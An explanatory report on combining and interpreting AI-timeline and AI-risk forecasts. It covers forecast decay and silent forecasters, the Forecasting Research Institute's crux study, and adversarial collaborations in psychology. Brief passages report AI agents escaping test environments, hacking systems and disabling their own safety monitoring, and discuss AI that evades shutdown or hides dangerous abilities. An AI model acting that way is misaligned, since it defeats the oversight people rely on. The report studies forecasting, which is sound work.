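There is much less evidence about whose long-range AI forecasts to trust. In the XPT, forecasters' short-run accuracy barely correlated with their long-run beliefs, and nobody yet has a track record on forecasts for 2050. Giving more weight to people who update often would mostly favor those who have a blog and are paid to write about timelines.

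### An inflation survey full of gaps

Economists have the same problem with the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. More than 130 people have taken part, and they skip rounds, leave for years and come back. In *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining year-ahead inflation forecasts. They tested the methods over 57 quarters, using the 16 forecasters who had answered most often.

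Their own model includes every forecaster, even those who skip a round, by estimating each absent forecaster's likely answer from the others' answers. If two people's forecasts usually move together and one person drops out, the other gains most of the missing one's influence. The combined forecast also becomes less certain because it draws on less information.

In the table below, the first column of numbers shows each method's typical error relative to a simple average of whoever answered that quarter. The second shows the probability density the method put on the actual inflation rate, also relative to the simple average. This is a typical figure for one quarter, calculated from the total over the 57 quarters, and higher is better.

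| Method | Typical error | Density on the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average whoever answered | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carry last answers forward | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| Fill gaps with the person's own past average | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Weight by past accuracy | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Model of entry and exit | 0.92–0.93 | about 1.8 |

The 1.13 for accuracy weights is doubtful, because the supplementary results of Johnson and colleagues imply about 1.00. The entry-and-exit model's larger advantage is in estimating uncertainty, which it did far better than anything else. Most of that gain came during the pandemic and the surge in inflation that followed, and in calmer years the model sometimes did worse than the simple average.

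In the inflation survey, carrying old answers forward did worse than ignoring absent forecasters, but that may not be true of AI timelines. The survey always asks about a year from now, so last year's answer was a forecast for a different date. A forecast of "within ten years" has the same problem, which a fixed date such as the end of 2030 avoids.

The model's success also depends on what it assumes about the missing forecasters. The main results use a correlation of 0.99 between forecasters, which assumes that absent forecasters think very much like those who are present. A correlation of 0.5 worked about as well, but with a correlation of zero, the model's typical error was 13% to 16% larger than the simple average's. A high correlation is reasonable for professional inflation forecasters, who read the same statistics and tend to make the same mistakes, but it would be a risky assumption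 for people who left the AI debate because they disagreed with everyone still in it.

### How decay turns silence into agreement

Imagine ten people who forecast an AI milestone on the same day. Five sceptics say 20%, five others say 70%, and the average is 45%. The sceptics then lose interest in the exercise and stop answering, while the others reaffirm their 70% every month. Nobody changes their mind. With a six-month half-life, the combined forecast does this:

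| Months after the sceptics stop | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 12 | 60% |
| 24 | 67% |

A reader of this series would see the probability rise steadily. If the chart also showed the weighted spread of opinion, the spread would shrink, and it would look as though the sceptics were being persuaded.

Leaving a person out of an average gives the same number as assuming that they agree with the average of everyone else. Gradually reducing the weight of an old forecast phases in this assumption, so the composition effect builds slowly, without a sudden jump that might prompt someone to ask what happened.

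Carrying the sceptics' 20% forward has the opposite fault, because it assumes that they have learned nothing in two years. After 24 months in this example, the two methods are equally wrong if the sceptics would now say about 42%. Decay is closer to the truth only if they would say more than that, which would mean they had privately moved almost half of the way towards the forecasters who kept updating.

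More elaborate weights don't solve this. Weighting people by how often they forecast penalises those who leave, since they stop adding forecasts while others continue. Hassoun and colleagues' method uses anonymous forecasts, so it can't distinguish forecasters changing their minds from new forecasters replacing old ones. If sceptics leave in June and enthusiasts arrive in July, the distribution of forecasts will shift and the method will discount the sceptics' forecasts.

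This danger is limited in a tournament, because the question soon closes and a crowd that has lost its best-informed sceptics scores badly. No one can score a forecast about 2040 for many years, and people may leave the AI debate because of their views.

### Choosing a rule

You can't choose a rule for weighting the old forecasts of 20% and 30% without looking up what the active forecasters, now at 60% and 70%, used to say, because the same four numbers could have two quite different histories. If the active forecasters were also at 20% and 30% in 2024, then everyone with a known record has moved a long way, the old forecasts are probably out of date, and giving them little weight is sensible. If they were already at 60% and 70% in 2024, the old forecasts look like one side of a lasting disagreement, and discounting them for age would erase it.

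Decay works best when people stop answering for reasons unrelated to their opinions and many others with similar opinions keep forecasting. An organiser can check the second condition by comparing the last forecasts of people who left with those the remaining members made at about the same time. If the two groups' forecasts are similar, decay removes old information without removing a point of view. The half-life should be based on how quickly forecasts on similar questions have gone out of date. If a half-life suits 81-day questions about elections and treaties, that is no reason to use it for a question about 2040.

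Carrying an old forecast forward is reasonable when the forecaster has missed only a round or two and little has happened since, or when they have said their view is unchanged. It is also reasonable when they explain why they are leaving, such as a researcher who writes that they still expect AGI after 2050 and are tired of repeating it. The forecast still needs correcting for the time that has passed, and it should keep its original date. After a major surprise, carrying forward even a forecast only a few weeks old is hard to defend.

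If the same panel has answered several times, you can try a crude version of what Johnson and colleagues did. Suppose the two active forecasters have risen from 50% and 60% to 60% and 70% since the others stopped. You might guess that the absent pair would also have risen by ten points, to 30% and 40%, which makes the combined forecast 50%. That is probably better than either 45% or 61%, but two of the four forecasts behind it are ones that nobody made. Anyone who publishes it should label it as an estimate and also give the result if the absent pair hadn't moved.

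When a group is small and disagrees strongly, as in most published tables of AI timelines, it is usually safest to report the old and new forecasts separately. The summary might read: "Two forecasters who answered in the past two months say 60% and 70%. Two who last answered in December 2024 and June 2025 said 20% and 30%, and have not confirmed or changed those figures." This is longer than "61%", but it shows readers the disagreement and that two of the four forecasts may be out of date. The XPT's forecasts from October 2022 belong with the older forecasts in such a summary, whatever weight a formula would give them.

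## Test whether two sides can still move each other

Two forecasters who have disagreed for years may both be responding sensibly to the evidence, or one of them may have stopped responding. You can't tell which from their current numbers unless each of them wrote down, before the evidence came in, how far it would move them.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected statements of this kind in April and May 2023, after its existential-risk tournament had ended without agreement. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to test or explain their disagreement, and asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) gives the full account. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version called *Belief updating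 in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle mentions only the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, where the 2024 subtitle had mentioned its "potential and pitfalls".

### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute chose 11 sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had defended that view well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. Their 11 opponents, the "concerned" group, were safety researchers and others who knew the subject. The Institute found them through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and expected them to put the chance above 10%.

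The two groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The participants also argued on a forum, and the sceptics read essays making the case for worry and questioned specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

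| Forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't even clear which way they moved as a group.

### Why the forecasts moved

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the public and political reaction to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, rather than to their opponents' arguments. One of those three was the median participant, who went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. That one change accounts for the whole fall in the concerned group's median, so the sceptics didn't cause the fall.

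The discussions had some effect. The most worried participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive. Another went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that our species' record of wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had thought.

Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. One of those who raised their forecast had guessed that events in the next seven years had a 50% chance of changing it, almost certainly upwards. This breaks the rule that a current belief should equal the average of the beliefs you expect to hold later. The sceptic noticed this and multiplied the forecast by ten, then later did so again, bringing it to 0.0001%.

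Small movements also occur in other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about a third of participants in adversarial collaborations in other sciences clearly reported that beliefs had shifted.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, the simplest of which was poor engagement. Some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worry, while others suspected that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics.

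In a closing survey, participants wrote down the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists were similar. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real examples of the danger among the sceptics' best arguments. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, though three of the concerned were dissatisfied.

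Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation in one place and strong evidence in another. Moderate seems right, because the concerned group spent less than half as long on the project as the other group, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is. The Institute also picked people with firm and well-developed views, who had probably met many of the opposing arguments before. The study shows that such people can understand each other and still disagree, but less informed people might change their views more.

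### Measuring what would change a mind

A second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test it, participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The Institute turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. All but one of these were about events by 2030. For each, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their forecast of catastrophe if it did. These two numbers and their current forecast determine what their forecast of catastrophe should be if the event doesn't happen.

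The Institute then calculated each question's "value of information", the amount a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. Call the catastrophe U and the crux C. The calculation uses a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

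Measuring changes in forecasts with base-10 logarithms gives more weight to a move from 0.1% to 0.2% than to an equal move from 15% to 15.1%, which suits a debate where many forecasts are tiny.

In the report's example, a concerned participant gives the catastrophe a 25% probability and a crux a 20% chance of happening. Their forecast would fall to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. The divergence is 0.0536 for the fall and 0.0025 for the rise, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013.

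That figure means little by itself, so the Institute compares it with the value of the best possible question, whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, the answer to that question is worth 0.244. The crux in the example is worth about 5% of this maximum, even though it has a one-in-five chance of cutting the forecast by three-quarters. This is typical of people's best questions. The median value of each person's most informative question is 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

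Several popular topics had no informational value for the median person on either side, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

### What each side said would move it

The table gives the median answers for some of the events participants considered. At the start, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 25%, and the sceptics' was 0.1%.

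| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: forecast if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: forecast if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named safety researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to AI alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
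| The tournament's superforecasters put the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1.0% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.0% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second far larger | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

The concerned group would respond most to news about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The median sceptic would ignore that news but would raise their forecast about tenfold if AI displayed dangerous abilities or caused great damage. Each side could therefore spend years resolving its own uncertainties without changing the other's forecast.

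Members of the concerned group disagreed about which way the METR result would move their forecasts, so the METR row makes the group seem indifferent to it. Five would have raised their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points. One would have dropped from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI would hide such abilities, so one that openly demonstrated them was probably safe.

With only 11 people in each group, many of the rankings are unreliable. When the Institute redrew its samples at random to see how much the rankings depended on who took part, most of the order among the sceptics' questions was noise. The rankings of the top questions on each side were more stable.

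### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. The Institute's second measure, the "value of discrimination", captures whether it would. It takes the disagreement between two people's forecasts, a and b, as KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), and then compares today's disagreement with the average disagreement once the answer is known:

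value of discrimination = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C + P(not C) × disagreement if not C]

The two people usually assign C different probabilities, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should disagree less afterwards.

By this measure the METR question was the best shared crux. The Institute illustrates it with two participants whose aliases are Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group:

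| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the METR finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability of the finding is 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that probability gives an average gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than today's. The reduction is 5.35% on the logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues report a slightly larger fall of 1.2 points, apparently because they took 5.35% of the original gap.

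The reduction is small because, with any crux, forecasters can't expect their own forecasts to move in a particular direction. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance, and weighted by that chance, her two possible future forecasts average 22.9%, which is her current forecast. The expected gap narrows only because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than she does. At the compromise chance of 22%, her average future forecast is 21.9%, which accounts for the one-point reduction. If both had given the finding the same chance, the expected gap could not have narrowed at all, however dramatic the finding.

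A crux greatly narrows a disagreement only when two people disagree strongly about whether it will happen and at least one of them would change their forecast a lot. In the Institute's invented example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't, but both would put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if it came. Learning the answer would, on average, halve the gap between their forecasts. None of the real questions came close to that. Sceptics who put the risk at 0.1% also had little room to predict large changes in their own forecasts, because they couldn't consistently give more than a 10% chance to events that would raise their estimate to 1%.

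Most of the expected convergence comes from cases where the alarming event doesn't happen. If METR doesn't find these abilities by the end of 2030, Yael becomes less worried and Blake's view barely changes. If METR does find them, the two disagree more than before.

Some questions would, on average, widen the gap. The question about the five safety researchers would widen it most. A concerned participant with the alias Riley would go from 30% to 15% if three of the researchers halved their estimates, and to 33.8% otherwise. A sceptic called Claire wouldn't move either way. Both think the researchers are unlikely to halve their estimates, so Riley would probably become slightly more worried and the gap would grow.

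### Agreement about the next thousand years

The third explanation, that the groups differ about the longer term, has better evidence. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

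At one participant's suggestion, the Institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

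The last row implies similar chances of a bad outcome, 40% according to one group and 30% according to the other. (The sceptics' first three rows add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians don't have to add up.) Several of those the study calls sceptics thought even a 1% risk of extinction was far too high. A summary that reports only "0.12% by 2100" would leave this out.

Still, the long horizon explains only part of the dispute. Even on the broad set of outcomes, the groups' forecasts for this century differed by a factor of almost five. The concerned group put the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the sceptics put it at 0.02%. The groups agreed about the year 3000, but nobody now alive will be able to check that forecast.

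### Different starting points and different authorities

The last explanation was that the groups disagree about how to reason as well as about AI. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments usually fail. The concerned group thought that the past was a poor guide to something this new. One concerned participant observed that each side treated a different outcome as the default, survival for the sceptics and extinction for the concerned. Sceptics reached a low probability of extinction by multiplying together the chances of everything that had to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned reached a low probability of survival by multiplying together the chances of everything that had to go right.

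Rosenberg and colleagues drew this explanation mostly from participants' comments, so it is more interpretation than tested result. But a theorem by the mathematician and economist Robert Aumann suggests that something like it must be happening. The theorem, as stated in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, is that rational people must have the same probabilities if they start from identical priors (their beliefs before seeing the evidence) and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and rationality. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end.

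The theorem works because an opponent's forecast is evidence. If you and I started with the same forecast and you are now at 25%, you must have seen something that I haven't. I should move towards you, and you should learn from how far I move. We can't both keep our forecasts once they are common knowledge. So if people keep disagreeing, at least one of the theorem's assumptions has failed.

The participants could see each other's forecasts, so they probably lacked shared priors or confidence in each other's reasoning. Different priors alone can keep honest people disagreeing indefinitely. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 25%, and they see evidence that both consider ten times likelier if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, which takes the first to 1% and the second to 77%. The gap grows from 25 points to 76, although they responded identically.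 Equally strong evidence against catastrophe would instead have taken them to 0.01% and 3%.

Different trust in a source has a different effect, because the two people no longer learn the same thing from the same event. Riley thinks the five safety researchers would become less worried mainly if the danger had fallen, while Claire thinks what they say has no bearing on the danger. Given their own assessments of the researchers, each is right to move as they said they would. They could still argue about the researchers' record, which would probably be more useful than arguing about extinction again.

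People can also accept the same fact but interpret it differently. The only question that looked past 2030 was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten participants said this growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. One concerned participant would have moved to a 60% chance of catastrophe because such growth would require very powerful AI. Another would have moved to 1% because only growth under human control counted, which implied that humans had learned to control AI.

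### A test for entrenchment

A lasting gap is therefore not evidence that anyone is entrenched. If METR announced the finding tomorrow and everyone updated as they had said they would, the median sceptic would be at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. The eight weeks of debate don't show entrenchment either, because the sceptics had said that demonstrations would move them and theoretical arguments wouldn't, and the project mostly offered them theoretical arguments.

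Forecasters show entrenchment when an event they named happens and they move much less than they said they would. One sceptic, Gus, was at 0.5% and said that the METR finding would take him to 5%, which would multiply his odds by about 10.5. If METR announced the finding and he went only to 1%, his odds would about double. On a log scale, that is about 30% of the move he promised (0.30 ÷ 1.02). If he went to 5%, he would pass the test, however far he remained from Yael.

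A single shortfall doesn't prove much, because people predict their own reactions badly. The concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts within weeks because of the political response to AI. Answers also changed with time spent. When asked to suppose that AI had caused two escalating disasters, the concerned group gave a median forecast of 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour's thought, below where they had started.

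The event may also happen in a weaker form than the forecaster had in mind. One sceptic expected that AI might technically meet the METR conditions "in an underwhelming way", and someone who had pictured a rogue AI could reasonably update less if that happened. Other news may also have arrived in the meantime, so forecasters should have a chance to explain why their update differs from the one they predicted.

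It would be hard to excuse a pattern, over several cruxes, of updating as promised when the news supports one's view and finding a reason not to when it doesn't. Tetlock found this asymmetry among political experts. Checking for it takes at least a handful of advance statements from each person about how they would update, including some about events that would support their view.

### What has happened since 2023

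Most of the questions don't resolve until 2030, but participants' answers already show which advances should leave their forecasts almost unchanged. One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%.

A solution should barely change the sceptics' forecasts of catastrophe. In 2023, their median forecast was 0.12% if AI solved such a mathematical problem and 0.10% if it didn't. It would therefore be unfair to call a sceptic entrenched for barely updating after AI solves one.

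Evidence on dangerous abilities matters more to the sceptics, but it is hard to match to the questions. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), ABC News reported two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

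Autonomous hacking is on the study's list of power-seeking behaviours, but the question based on this list also required developers to try to disable or destroy an expensive system because of such behaviour. The METR question required an evaluator to find three abilities together, including evading shutdown outside a controlled environment. The reported incidents are the kind of real-world demonstration sceptics had asked for, but they don't fully meet the conditions of either question. Even if developers had shut such a system down, the median sceptic had said they would raise their forecast only to 0.2%.

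Disputes about whether a crux has happened will probably get worse as the evidence nears the threshold. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that, for a model that needs specialised hardware, evading shutdown would be far harder than the other two abilities. Opponents who write a crux today should agree on how to count a partial result and who will decide.

Nobody seems to have published new forecasts from the 22 participants since the study ended. Their old forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, listed under aliases. Some people changed their main forecast during the project, so a check should start from the forecast they gave alongside each crux. The Institute is best placed to do this because it knows who the participants are. It could ask them now, rather than waiting until 2030, what they forecast today and whether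 the incidents of 2026 came close to what they had in mind.

### When the people you trust go quiet

Of the questions about events by 2030, each group learned most from the one about whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether superforecasters would come to put the risk at 5% or more, and the concerned group's was whether the five safety researchers would halve their estimates. The concerned group would have learned a little from the superforecasters, but the median sceptic would have learned nothing from the researchers.

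This could be deference, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants more likely treated their peers' opinions as a sign of what had happened. If people whose judgment you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would change yours. That is a reasonable way to use other people's work, but it requires them to publish it.

The answer to the question about the researchers depends on whether three of the five *say* that their estimates have halved. If three have halved them but one of those three never mentions it, the answer is no. Riley's forecast then rises to 33.8% instead of falling to 15%, because Riley takes the silence as a sign that the researcher is still worried.

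Silence could similarly keep the sceptics from updating. Five superforecasters at 0.1% might each privately see a reason to go to 1%, notice that the other four are still at 0.1%, and decide that the reason is weaker than it looked. None of them would publish a change, so each would keep giving the others evidence that nothing had changed.

Anyone who uses peers' opinions as a crux should record whether those peers changed their minds, reaffirmed their view, or haven't said. Only the first two are evidence about AI. Where the researchers haven't said, Riley would learn more from sending them five emails than from watching what they post for another year.

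## Set up a joint study between opponents

Opponents who have named a crux can wait to see how it turns out or design a study of it together. Psychologists and neuroscientists have been trying joint studies for decades. The opponents seldom change each other's minds, but they have sometimes learned exactly where they disagree, and occasionally that they were both partly right.

### Where the method comes from

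In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman traced the idea to an argument with his wife and fellow psychologist, Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would explain within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. When she designed a test of his theory and won, he did the same.

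Kahneman used the phrase "15 IQ point benefit" to describe how people seem to become cleverer once they have a bad result to explain. Before the result, it is hard to think of an extra assumption that would reconcile a theory with an awkward outcome, so people provisionally concede that the outcome would count against the theory. Afterwards they can work backwards from the result to find one. He thought they did this in good faith.

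Kahneman disliked published exchanges of critique and reply even more. He said critics tend to summarise a caricature of the other side and then refute its weakest argument, so he began proposing joint research. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) set out rules for what they believed was a new method. Four months later, they acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Edwin Locke had already run a similar project with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

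### The steps

Most of these steps come from the 2001 rules. The second is an addition that answers Kahneman's complaint about caricatures.

1. Agree on the claim in dispute, including how to measure it. Opponents sometimes use one word for two different things.
2. Restate the other side's view until the people who hold it accept the summary.
3. Choose a test that could embarrass either side. Each side should look for results that would change its mind at least somewhat.
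4. Write down predictions, along with how each side would interpret a result it doesn't expect. Many researchers now also preregister, which means publishing the plan before they collect data.
5. Name an arbiter whom both sides trust. The arbiter records the predictions, settles arguments about design and controls the data.
6. Publish together, by an agreed deadline. Opponents who still disagree write separate discussions of a fixed length.

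Under the rules, participants also accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more. This makes some use of the ingenuity people show in explaining away results they dislike, because the losing side has to test any new explanation it thinks of.

### A dispute that survived three experiments

Mellers was the arbiter in a dispute between Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig about "Linda", an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. Most people who read her description think she is more likely to be a bank teller and active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had attributed this mistake, the conjunction effect, to judging probability by resemblance. Hertwig thought some people misread "and". If you invite "friends and colleagues" to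 a party, you don't mean only the people who are both.

Hertwig expected the mistake to disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman expected it to persist. They gave separate groups of students one description each and asked how many of 100 women like Linda would fit it. In the first experiment, each student also estimated how many would fit one unrelated category, high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed a version without any other category, and Kahneman proposed one with five, which students had to rank before estimating.

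| Average estimate out of 100 | One other category | No other category | Five other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Wording with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Wording with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction about "and are" held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's held in the second. Neither had expected the result to depend on the unrelated categories. Both had expected a third wording, "who are", to remove the effect, but it didn't in the first experiment.

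Afterwards, Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, but thought it was too early to rule ambiguity out when other categories were present. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had refuted that explanation, though he admitted that the second had surprised him completely. Mellers and colleagues wrote that they had disagreed at the start and still did. Although Kahneman and Hertwig ended on cordial terms, Kahneman later recalled that the project was sometimes quite unpleasant, because they both wanted to win and didn't entirely trust each other.

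### A dispute that mostly dissolved

In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers started by agreeing that both findings were valid and that Killingsworth's measure was more sensitive. He had asked 33,391 working adults to rate how they felt on a continuous scale several times a day, whereas the 2010 study used yes-or-no questions about the day before.

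They then guessed that the plateau would appear only among unhappy people and looked for it in Killingsworth's data. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, which is not statistically different from zero. At the 30th percentile, it barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th percentile, it became steeper, which nobody had predicted.

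Each side had made a mistake. Kahneman and Deaton's yes-or-no questions couldn't distinguish contented people from delighted ones, since well-off respondents averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings. They had in effect measured unhappiness and drawn conclusions about everyone. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid that, as income rose, happiness leveled off among the least happy people and climbed at an increasing rate among the happiest.

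Fatherly quoted Killingsworth as concluding that the two findings "aren't necessarily incompatible". Mellers, again the arbiter, told Progressive Charlestown (2023) that such work takes far more self-discipline than the standard procedure.

This dispute was unusually easy to settle because the data already existed, both sides trusted them, and each could keep a version of its main finding. Killingsworth and colleagues said they had been lucky that the two studies matched so closely. They also warned readers not to assume that Deaton, who took no part, endorses their conclusions.

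### A test of two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium ran a much larger project, which Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues describe in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). Supporters of the workspace theory hold that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Supporters of integrated information theory hold that consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and they locate it mainly towards the back of the brain.

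Both camps helped write the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing them. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. They used three methods to record the brain activity of 256 people who looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

Workspace supporters had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes implanted in patients' prefrontal areas recorded that pattern. Integrated information supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. Each theory also passed some tests. For example, activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, as integrated information theory implies.

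Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and let each camp write its own interpretation. Kahneman had predicted in his lecture that theorists in these projects would go back on their promise to take bad results seriously. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, workspace supporters have since published their own reading of the data. That alone doesn't prove Kahneman right, because the study's format invited separate readings.

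The choice of predictions made a loss easy to explain away. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* calls all three predictions quite peripheral, because they concern brain activity and depend on many further assumptions. A supporter can give up one of those assumptions and keep the theory. Ferrante and colleagues made a similar point, but also said that the theories' mathematical cores are hard to test directly.

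The camps have at least kept working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors include leading supporters of both theories.

### A collaboration with AI assistance

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dispute about how people judge crowds. People shown a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belongs to an ethnic minority. The two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the group is also a minority where they live.

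Language models extracted the competing claims from the debate, organised them and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. People overestimated more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their community. After seeing the results, the camps differed less in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

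The study doesn't show that AI caused the convergence, because it included no comparison with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. The question was also unusually suitable because an experiment could answer it directly. The researchers suggest that an AI tool can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. That may not work in a dispute about AI timelines, where a sceptic could reasonably object to a summary by a model whose maker profits from short timelines. Opponents could still use a model to draft the list of claims, as long as each side corrects its own part.

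### What counted as success

| Study | Changed minds | What happened to the dispute | What others gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | Each side conceded a limit to its claim | It moved from the word "and" to the effect of comparisons | Three experiments and an unexpected cause |
| Income and happiness | Both sides accepted one explanation | It mostly ended for those who took part | A better analysis of existing data |
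| Consciousness | No reported conversions | It remains open | A large data set and failed predictions on both sides |
| Minority salience | Confidence converged | It narrowed | Two preregistered experiments |

Mellers and colleagues said in 2001 that a project succeeds if it yields surprising results, insightful discussion and new hypotheses, whether or not anyone agrees, which is an easy standard to meet. Kahneman gave a better reason to value messy results, which is that researchers tend to design experiments that favour their own theories, often without noticing, while an opponent pushes for experiments that don't. When both sides turn out to be wrong, readers learn about weaknesses in the theories that neither side would have looked for.

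Someone summarising forecasts can use each of these outcomes differently. If the opponents change their minds, their old forecasts need replacing. If they only narrow their dispute, the forecasts stay the same, but the narrower dispute suggests a better question for the next survey. Better data are useful even if the opponents don't work together again.

### The case for the method, and the objections

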